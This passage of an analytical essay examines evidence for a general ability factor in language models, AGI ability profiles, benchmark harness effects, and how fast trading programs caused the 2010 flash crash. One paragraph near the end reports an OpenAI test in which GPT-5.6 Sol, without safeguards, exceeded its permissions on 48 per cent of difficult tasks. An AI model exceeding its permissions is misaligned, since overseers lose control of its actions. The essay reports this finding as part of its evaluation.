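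The high correlations may be partly due to the choice of tests. Models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and chance has little effect on scores from such long tests. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also similar, as nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, and none of them involved spatial reasoning. However, two short sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test correlated at only 0.35, the lowest figure in the study, so a test's subject is a poor guide to what it measures.

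*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes two smaller studies. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that one component explained about 80 per cent of the variance among 77 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to tests that don't cover all the abilities that matter. Psychologists spent decades assembling a broad enough set of tests for people, and AI may need a different set.

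Researchers have since used larger samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and finds that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance. It attributes this partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that involve looking up details in a list correlated at 0.93, while a test of sports knowledge and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at only 0.11.

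*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) has the largest sample, with 5,055 models, and analyses their answers to 858 separate questions instead of their total scores. Of its three factors, one depends mainly on two tests of common sense, and another on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Even this much data was not enough to identify the best model on any factor. Each of the top five could plausibly rank first, and many of them could also rank dozens or hundreds of places lower.

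| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Language tasks | Three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | First component about 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | General factor 66%, one narrower factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor, 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | Average correlation 0.64, five factors |
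| *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* | 5,055 | 858 questions | Three factors |

The number of factors is partly the researchers' choice. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* uses three because that made the results stable and easy to interpret, while Kearns chose five after comparing the data with random numbers. The percentages also aren't strictly comparable, since some are for principal components and others for common factors. But every study that reports correlations finds them mostly or entirely positive, so the positive manifold among language models is not in serious doubt.

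### Is the common factor weakening?

Krakauer argues that the common factor was strongest around 2023 and has weakened since. He collected the scores of 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores are missing because developers report different tests. (He says 42 per cent are present, but his count of 246 out of 546 is 45 per cent.) Only 19 models have scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those 19, the first component explains 90 per cent of the variance.

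Krakauer then divided the models by release date and compared them on four of the benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four released later. He attributes the fall to specialisation, especially the arrival of models that work through a problem at length before answering. He says four models are too few to confirm the fall statistically.

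Four models are too few to show anything. If their scores on four tests were random, the first component would still explain about 60 per cent of the variance on average, because scores from so few models often correlate strongly by chance.

The table that reports these periods also contains an arithmetical slip. With four tests, the eigenvalues (the variances of the components) must add up to 4. In the last period, 64 per cent of 4 is 2.56, and Krakauer gives the second eigenvalue as 1.88, which already makes 4.44. The likely cause is that his method divides by the number of models, n, at one step and by n − 1 at another, so that every eigenvalue is too large by a factor of n/(n − 1). Correcting for this gives

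1.88 × 3/4 = 1.41

for the last period. For the earliest one, which has three models, the second eigenvalue falls from 1.24 to 0.83. Researchers often count a factor only if its eigenvalue is above 1, so the hint of a second factor disappears from the earliest period but remains in the last. The percentages don't change.

Krakauer's better evidence uses all five benchmarks. The first component accounts for 92 per cent of the variance in scores among seven models, but 77 per cent among the next seven. He argues that general progress can't explain this drop, because models within each period are nearly the same age. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six, and scores on competition mathematics were rising by about 34 points a year. More general progress therefore took place during the earlier period, which would raise the correlations between its scores.

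He also finds that after he removes the common factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of hidden trade-offs, in which a model gains at one thing by losing at another. Yet the method makes negative correlations almost unavoidable. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be

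−1/(5 − 1) = −0.25

which is almost exactly what he found.

The remaining correlations include one of 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and one of 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming. These suggest two narrower abilities below the common factor, though 19 models is a small sample.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index makes it possible to compare models released years apart. No single benchmark can do this, because one that suits models from one period is too easy or too hard for models from another.

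The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. An S-shaped curve then predicts the score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is the steepness of the curve, which differs between benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores one half. The values of C, D and a are the ones that best fit all the recorded scores. Since the scale has no natural units, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

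On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a steepness of 0.2, a model at 130 would score 5 per cent and a model at 150 would score 73 per cent. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and the same steepness, they would score 88 per cent and over 99 per cent. The index uses the scores of models tested on both benchmarks to estimate how far apart the two difficulties are, so it can compare models that have no test in common.

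Equal steps on the index are not necessarily equal steps in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. In both cases, the statistical model's assumptions determine the size of the steps, so a claim that AI gains a steady number of points a year depends on those assumptions too.

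The index also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability, so it can't by itself show that models have a single general ability. Epoch's evidence for the assumption is that the benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, so a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in programming almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

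Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index and finds that the first component explains only about half of the variance. Krakauer's figure of 90 per cent comes from five benchmarks of written questions or short programming exercises, while Epoch's data also include games, video and tasks that require operating a computer. Many scores are missing from Epoch's data, and the analysis fills each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models, which may strengthen the correlation between scores.

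A second component is on the edge of statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five, including GPT-5, are all from OpenAI. Epoch calls this component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's priorities.

Claudiness is weak evidence about the structure of intelligence in general, because another company's decision to specialise could produce a different second component. But it shows that a developer can improve some abilities faster than others, which a single number for each model wouldn't capture.

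### What could produce a common factor?

Release date is the simplest explanation. Imagine that half the models in a sample come from 2023 and score about 30 on two tests, while the other half come from 2025 and score about 80 on both. Within each year, scores vary by 10 points or so (one standard deviation), and the two tests are unrelated. Across the whole sample they still correlate at

25² / (25² + 10²) = 0.86

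because the newer models are ahead on both. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns of this effect in its own data, where models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Krakauer tested the explanation by estimating how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time, then comparing each model's scores with those predicted by its release date. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Release date therefore explains some of the common factor but not most of it, at least among these 19 models.

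Another possible explanation is size, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54, and the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each of the 19 tasks, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from about 62 to 49 per cent.

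Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. In the simplest analysis, one factor explains 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks share. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which takes size into account, two large factors replace it, explaining 41 and 36 per cent. But that analysis also converts the scores to a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom. With the conversion alone, Kearns got nearly the same result, 41 and 37 per cent, so the split came from the change of scale and had little to do with size.

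Even if size accounted for the whole common factor, the factor could still reflect a real general ability. Greater size might give a network more of some general capacity, which would make it better at everything. Or a larger network might have room for more separate facts and skills, as in Thomson's model of the mind. Size alone can't show which explanation is right. It is also an incomplete measure of what went into a model, since two networks of the same size can learn from very different amounts of text.

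Krakauer names shared training data as a third possibility, because most language models learn from much the same text on the internet. He doesn't test it. Correlations come from differences between models, so the shared text could produce them only if some developers used more of it or prepared it better than others. A developer with better data on every subject would have a model that was better at both history and law, whether or not the two draw on a common ability.

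A related problem is that many models share a design, so they are not independent cases. Kearns's sample starts from a public ranking of 4,576 models that contains only 64 distinct designs. This may matter less than expected, because Ilić and Gignac got very similar results when they repeated their analysis on samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, which contained many more near copies.

Scores may rise together because developers work on every well-known benchmark at once, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that do everything. A company with a large budget would then lead on most benchmarks,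 and the scores would look almost the same as in the deep world.

AI abilities have sometimes risen separately and sometimes together. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word overtook specialised programs at many tasks. Epoch counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material may be stronger evidence, though training on one kind of task could still turn out to help with others.

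Epoch suggests checking whether the common factor also predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for it. A more convincing test would be to train a model further on programming alone. If its scores in law and medicine also rose, that would favour a general ability. If only its programming scores rose, the common factor would look more like the cost-of-living index to which Thomson compared g, an accurate summary that causes nothing. None of these factor studies includes such an experiment, and their correlations can't substitute for one.

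If we live in the deep world, progress on any task brings progress on the rest at no extra cost. If we live in the contingent world, Epoch points out, developers have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark. Abilities will then rise together only as long as the money lasts and someone thinks each ability is worth paying for, and abilities that nobody tests or buys would fall behind.

### Why it need not be the human g

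Even if AI models share a common factor, it could differ from the one among people. The clearest evidence comes from giving both groups the same tests. Most people get nearly everything right on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do the reverse. A single scale can't fit both results, because GPQA is the harder test for most people and ARC-AGI is the harder one for these models.

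*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities for each test taker instead of one. The abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. The test takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The four-ability model predicts scores that the researchers held back much better than a single scale does.

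The exact number of abilities is less certain. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, and at first the calculation gave a different answer each time. To make the answers more consistent, the researchers had to assume that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones, and that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at all four abilities. The second assumption builds some of the human positive manifold into the result. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The study is good evidence that a single scale can't describe both people and machines, but weaker evidence that four scales are enough.

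The usual benchmarks also leave out much of what human intelligence tests measure. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of short-term memory or processing speed, although machines' memory and speed are central to the worry about narrow superhuman AI. They also lacked good tests of solving unfamiliar problems, which is often the best single indicator of g in people. They therefore named their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill gained from training on similar material. Krakauer wrongly reports that they decided in favour of achievement.

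Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would give up the search for a hidden trait. They show that models' rankings on ARC-AGI differ from their rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, so a high score on a supposed test of intelligence doesn't guarantee answers that people prefer. They propose measuring generality directly, as a model's average performance over a wide range of tasks, together with how its success changes as tasks get harder. This avoids any claim about what causes the scores, but someone still has to choose how to weight the tasks, as with Legg and Hutter's formula.

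A hospital that knows a model's score on a law exam can reasonably guess how the model will compare with others on a medical exam. But because the two factors differ, the hospital can't assume that the model can also count the chairs in a waiting room, as it could with a human lawyer.

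## Which human abilities have machines magnified?

Machines have magnified exact calculation and the recall of a wide range of facts far beyond human level. The claim that they have also magnified memory in general and speed of decision is only partly true. In 2025, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5, scored zero for forming lasting memories and was slow at simple tasks with images and sound.

### A profile with a zero in it

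An ability profile scores each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Bengio, a co-author, elsewhere sets the standard at human experts.

The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which combines Carroll's hierarchy with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. Horn did not believe in a general factor, so the list doesn't depend on one. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

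| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
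| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5's total is 57, more than double GPT-4's 27, but the total depends on how the scores are combined. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) offers a set of weights that gives reasoning 14 per cent and memory storage only 7, which would raise GPT-5's total to 64. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses geometric means, which fall sharply if any score is very low. GPT-5's working memory score then drops from 44 per cent to about 2, because it scored zero for holding sounds in mind. Using the same method across all ten abilities would bring GPT-5's total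 to zero or close to it.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. They add the scores for separate abilities, but multiplying them would fit that comparison better. They do warn that a system could score 90 in total and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

A bigger limitation for assessing the worry about superhuman machines is that the profile's marks stop at human level. GPT-5 got the full 10 marks in mathematics for solving what a very capable adult can solve, and a system a thousand times better would also get 10. The profile can therefore show where machines fall short of people, but not how far they exceed them.

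Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a different scale, a Google DeepMind framework with ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking). They would give the same tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what percentage of the adults the system beats. So far they have drawn profiles only for imaginary systems, because several faculties lack good tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a hackathon to build the missing tests.

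The percentage of people a machine outperforms also cannot exceed 100. A program that multiplies slightly faster than the fastest person and one that is a billion times faster both outperform 100% of people. Measuring how much a machine has magnified an ability requires a unit such as digits or seconds.

### Facts, text in view and lasting memories

Language models can recall more facts than any person. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues tested six older models, from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. All six got the highest possible score for general information, placing them above 99.9 per cent of people.

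Language models' recall is much less reliable than it is broad. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero out of four points for avoiding invented answers. One of their sample questions is about the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never took place. An encyclopedia has no entry for this campaign, but a model may describe it in detail. Most people can tell when they have never heard of something, but this ability has not grown in models along with their store of facts.

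A language model can also use any text in its context window, which holds the user's request, any attached documents and the conversation so far. On the Wechsler test of repeating digits, which stops at nine digits, the six models again got the highest score. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote tests with strings of up to 1,600 items. Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of Google's later models, made no mistakes when matching, reversing or sorting the strings.

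The model's test differs from the human one, so this result doesn't show that its working memory is nearly two hundred times larger than ours. In the human test, a psychologist reads the digits aloud once and the person repeats them from memory. In the new test, the model can refer to the whole string while it picks the right answer from four options. A person given the same material on paper could get full marks by checking the digits one at a time, though Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report no human scores on these tests. The machine's advantage is that it can compare very long strings without losing its place, presumably much faster than a person could. This isn't memory in the ordinary sense, but it is useful for checking a contract.

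The advantage also depends on the type of material. GPT-5 got full marks for working with text it had just seen, but a quarter of the marks for images and none for sounds.

GPT-5 scored zero on lasting memory. The tasks include summarising the end of a draft novel the user shared the day before and laying out a balance sheet in the format people agreed on that week. GPT-5 could describe the Congress of Vienna in detail, but it could not describe the previous day's meeting unless someone supplied a record of it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this lack of memory is perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI.

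Developers work around language models' lack of long-term memory by loading documents into the context window or connecting the model to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to compensate for a weakness, which makes the system look more general than it is. They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fail on tasks where the model must accumulate information over days or weeks.

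People also use notes to supplement their memory, though. A doctor who reads a patient's file before an appointment isn't considered to have amnesia, and a score of zero is too harsh for a system that does the job with good notes. But notes contain only what someone thought to write down, and a doctor who has seen ten thousand patients has also learned things she couldn't put in a file. The published scores stop at GPT-5, so they can't show how far newer models have closed this gap.

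### Arithmetic and mathematics

Ordinary software magnified human arithmetic long before recent AI, which has added little to it. A calculator follows a fixed procedure that gives the right product every time. A language model on its own produces a number piece by piece, much as it produces a sentence, and may get a digit wrong. It can avoid this problem by writing a short program for a computer to run.

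Mathematical reasoning has improved far more. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for arithmetic but none for geometry or calculus, and they gave GPT-5 full marks for all three. FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems from Epoch AI, is much harder, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version of GPT-5, on 48 of these problems. Each run solved six, or 13 per cent, and together they solved eight different problems. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 98 per cent for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. By then Epoch had corrected the set and reduced it to 43 problems, so Astra missed one.

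OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems, which raises the suspicion that its models had seen the answers. The results for GPT-5 Pro don't support this. It solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch had withheld (25 per cent) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11 per cent), though these numbers are small. A nearly perfect score like Astra's must include withheld problems, provided that Epoch went on withholding them.

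Mathematicians wrote the problems and their solutions, so people can solve each one, but probably no one person could solve them all. OpenAI claims in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, has gone further and settled open questions such as the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that dates from the 1970s. If so, machines now do more in mathematics than calculate.

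### Time per answer and time per correct answer

Some programs, such as those that trade shares, make decisions far faster than people. Language models are harder to judge. GPT-5 earned its three points for speed by reading, writing and doing simple sums quickly. It got nothing for reaction time, spotting a target in a picture or moving a mouse pointer. It was also often slow to answer in its "thinking" mode, in which it works through a problem before replying.

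Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and the network, but they want researchers to measure it for every faculty. A driverless car has to recognise a hazard in time, and an assistant that takes six hours to book a flight isn't much use.

A fast answer may still not save time if it is often wrong. Suppose that each attempt takes t minutes, that checking it takes c minutes, and that it is correct with probability p. On average it takes 1/p attempts to get a correct answer, so the expected time is

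(t + c) / p

Suppose a model answers in one minute and is right one time in five, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each answer. A correct result takes (1 + 15)/0.2 = 80 minutes on average. An expert who does the job correctly in an hour finishes sooner, despite taking sixty times as long per answer. Making the model twice as fast would save only two and a half minutes, whereas making it right four times in five would cut the total to 20. If checking takes almost no time, as when a computer can test a program automatically, the model is much faster than the expert even at one in five.

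This calculation is often too optimistic because it gives every new attempt the same chance of success as the first. If GPT-5 Pro had had a one-in-eight chance on every FrontierMath problem, two independent runs would have solved about 11 of the 48. They solved eight, because four problems were solved in both runs. Many of the problems were beyond the model's reach, and trying those again quickly doesn't help.

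### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's test, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules as they go. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI model scored about half of one per cent. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. (ARC Prize is the organisation that runs the test.)

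The two runs used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses the record when it gets long. The higher-scoring run cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The two scores differ mostly because of a kind of memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter was about 3.7 times faster, so memory affects a model's speed as well as its score.

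OpenAI had noticed a similar effect in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense the record. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with these changes. This is an extreme example of jaggedness, since OpenAI credits the same model with settling that old conjecture about networks.

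Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the purpose. Comparisons between models should use the same harness, so Astra's 62.7 per cent should be compared with Sol's 7.8. News reports, including TNW's, compared 99.9 with 7.8, which exaggerates the gain. The higher score is more informative about what machines can do. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, although they admit this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. In this case the higher score is the better one to compare with human performance, because human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next without special software.

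Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It seems to have learned the rules of unfamiliar games efficiently. That ability is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, and it was not part of the original worry. But the memory that helped Astra lasts for one game, and finishing a game is a much smaller feat than remembering a colleague's preferences for a year.

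### Do the gaps stay where they are?

The older models were very good with facts but very bad with pictures. On the visual part of the Wechsler test, five of the six scored below 99 per cent of people, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached only the 10th percentile. All six got nearly the lowest possible score for spotting what was missing from a picture.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that the design of these models is at fault, and that making them bigger may not be enough. Their most interesting evidence is a set of algebra problems about balanced scales, which they wrote once in words and once in pictures. These are some of their results for three generations of Google's Gemini models, in per cent:

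| Test | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra in words | 62 | 90 | 97 |
| Algebra in pictures | 28 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 36 | 62 | 80 |
| Spotting a missing part | 55 | 63 | 80 |
| Reversing a string of digits | 56 | 89 | 100 |

The gap between words and pictures was huge in the first model and had gone by the third, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent flaw in the design, at least for algebra. The models improved more slowly at spotting a missing part, but Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suggest this could be due to a shortage of good visual training material rather than a design flaw. That test has only 49 questions, so the latest score could be off by 10 points or more. It isn't safe to treat any weakness in today's models as a fixed feature of machines.

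Krakauer thinks a different gap has opened since late 2024, between models that are good at long chains of reasoning and models that are good at recalling facts. He bases this on the same four recent models that were too few to show that the common factor was weakening.

OpenAI now advertises Astra as the best model in the world at using a computer, a year after GPT-5 got no points for moving a pointer. That claim compares Astra with other models and doesn't show that it is better than an office worker.

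### Bodies and other people

All these profiles separate thinking from acting. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues dropped the Wechsler tests that require using the hands. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot in their list, but leave touch and smell for a later version. None of this work tested a robot, so it gives no reason to think that machines have matched people at physical tasks, let alone surpassed them.

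Thinking and physical ability probably can't be separated cleanly. A nurse helping a patient to sit up feels him stiffen, guesses that his hip hurts, says something reassuring and changes her grip. Dividing that into a thinking part and a physical part would lose what makes her good at it. However, people with severe paralysis can reason as well as anyone, so much thinking must be possible without movement. Most of them still learned to think by living among objects and other people, which a language model has not done.

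Most tests of social ability are written. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, a shopper carries a can of crisps to a supermarket till, and the model has to judge whether the shopper is likely to know that the crisps inside have gone mouldy. GPT-5 got full marks on such questions about other people's beliefs, and GPT-4 got none. The six older models also did extremely well on the Wechsler comprehension questions, which are partly about social rules. These results are good evidence that models can describe what people think and how they ought to behave, but poor evidence that a model would comfort a grieving relative well. Burnell and colleagues list social cognition among the areas where good tests are most lacking.

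What a system can do is also different from what it tends to do. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and OpenAI says Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own product and based the test on one earlier incident, so the result doesn't establish that Astra would show the same restraint elsewhere.

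Melanie Mitchell doubts that the available methods can measure machine cognition well. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends borrowing from psychologists who study babies and animals, because they can't assume that their subjects think as adults do. The interview also covers Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped out correct answers with his hoof by watching for tiny movements that his questioners made without realising it.

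The digit tests can be misread in the same way. The answers are correct and the scores are accurate, but anyone who takes the scores as a measure of memory size has misidentified the skill. Mitchell's objection matters little when Astra solves a research problem, since the solution can be right however Astra reached it, but it matters much more when someone uses a score on one task to predict how a machine will do at another.

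### Does "narrow" still fit?

"Narrow" accurately describes a calculator or a chess program. Hendrycks and colleagues also apply it to current AI, which they consider narrower overall than a well-educated person but far smarter at some tasks. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues worry that AI development is producing highly specialised systems instead of general ones.

A system that solves research problems in mathematics, learns unfamiliar games and answers questions about law has a wide range of abilities with gaps in it, so "strange intelligence" and Schneider's "savant system" are better names for it than "narrow". The gaps also change over time. Anyone who described machines in 2024 as good with words and hopeless with pictures would have had to revise that within two years.

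This changes the second step of the worry, that machines extend a few abilities far past human level. The list of magnified abilities has grown from arithmetic and recall to include much of mathematics, and it no longer matches the narrow conception of intelligence that the worry began with. The fourth step is that moral judgement will lose standing. Neither list of ten abilities includes moral judgement, so neither profile would show whether a machine had become better or worse at it.

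## Can narrow superhuman abilities add up to a society of powerful machines?

Narrow abilities can add up to a system that nobody can control while it runs. This happened on the US stock market in 2010, when the only superhuman ability involved was speed. It is much less certain that narrow abilities can add up to something as capable as a society. In experiments published in 2026, groups of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) mostly did no better than their best member unless someone told them whom to trust.

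### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff at the CFTC and the SEC, the two agencies that regulate American markets, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote that report at length in *The Flash Crash*. The crash began with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. E-minis trade only electronically, and each was then worth about $50,000.

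At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, as did slower investors. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen by 5 per cent.

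The high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. According to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the trade publication FOW, they traded over 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds and ended with only about 200 more than they started with.

This trading made the fund's program sell faster. If traders exchange 5,000 contracts in a minute, a 9 per cent target means selling 450. If fast programs then pass the same contracts among themselves until volume is eight times higher, roughly the increase during the crash, the target rises to 3,600, although no new buyer has appeared. At that rate, selling 75,000 contracts takes about 20 minutes, which is how long the fund took. An earlier sale of the same size took more than five hours, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

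At 2:45:28, when orders to buy had dropped below 1 per cent of their level that morning, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 it had almost fully recovered. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while the price was rising. Meanwhile the crash had spread to individual shares. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, many of them for small investors, went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40.

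Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade and the accounts behind it. They conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, because these traders tend to take the last contracts available at a price just before it moves. They also think such crashes probably do little lasting damage to how markets allocate money.

None of these programs needed any ability beyond trading, and people at the fund had chosen the rule that set off the crash. But for half an hour, the programs' speed gave them a large influence on the prices of hundreds of securities. The programs had no ability to judge what a company was worth, and many of those prices were absurd.

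### Price jumps too fast for people

The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for smaller and faster events of the same kind (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*). They counted an event if a price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about a dozen per trading day. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds, whereas a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

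Events lasting longer than about a second followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size made an event rarer by the same factor, but shorter events did not. Johnson and colleagues put the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes, and conclude that people stop participating in the market at these speeds. The published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), describes an abrupt transition to an "all-machine phase".

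Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader remembers the last m price moves and uses whichever of its strategies has worked best lately. There are 2^(m+1) possible strategies, and what matters is how many there are for each of the N traders:

η = 2^(m+1) / N

If 1,000 traders remember twelve moves each, there are 8,192 strategies, so few traders share one. If they remember only four moves, there are 32 strategies with about 31 traders on each, who all buy or sell at once. By the model's formulas, this makes the typical price swing at least three times as large. A program that has to act within milliseconds must be simple and can't use much past data, so in fast markets many programs should share each strategy. In a press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson calls the result a "cyber mob". If he is right, the programs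 became dangerous as a group because they gave up memory for speed.

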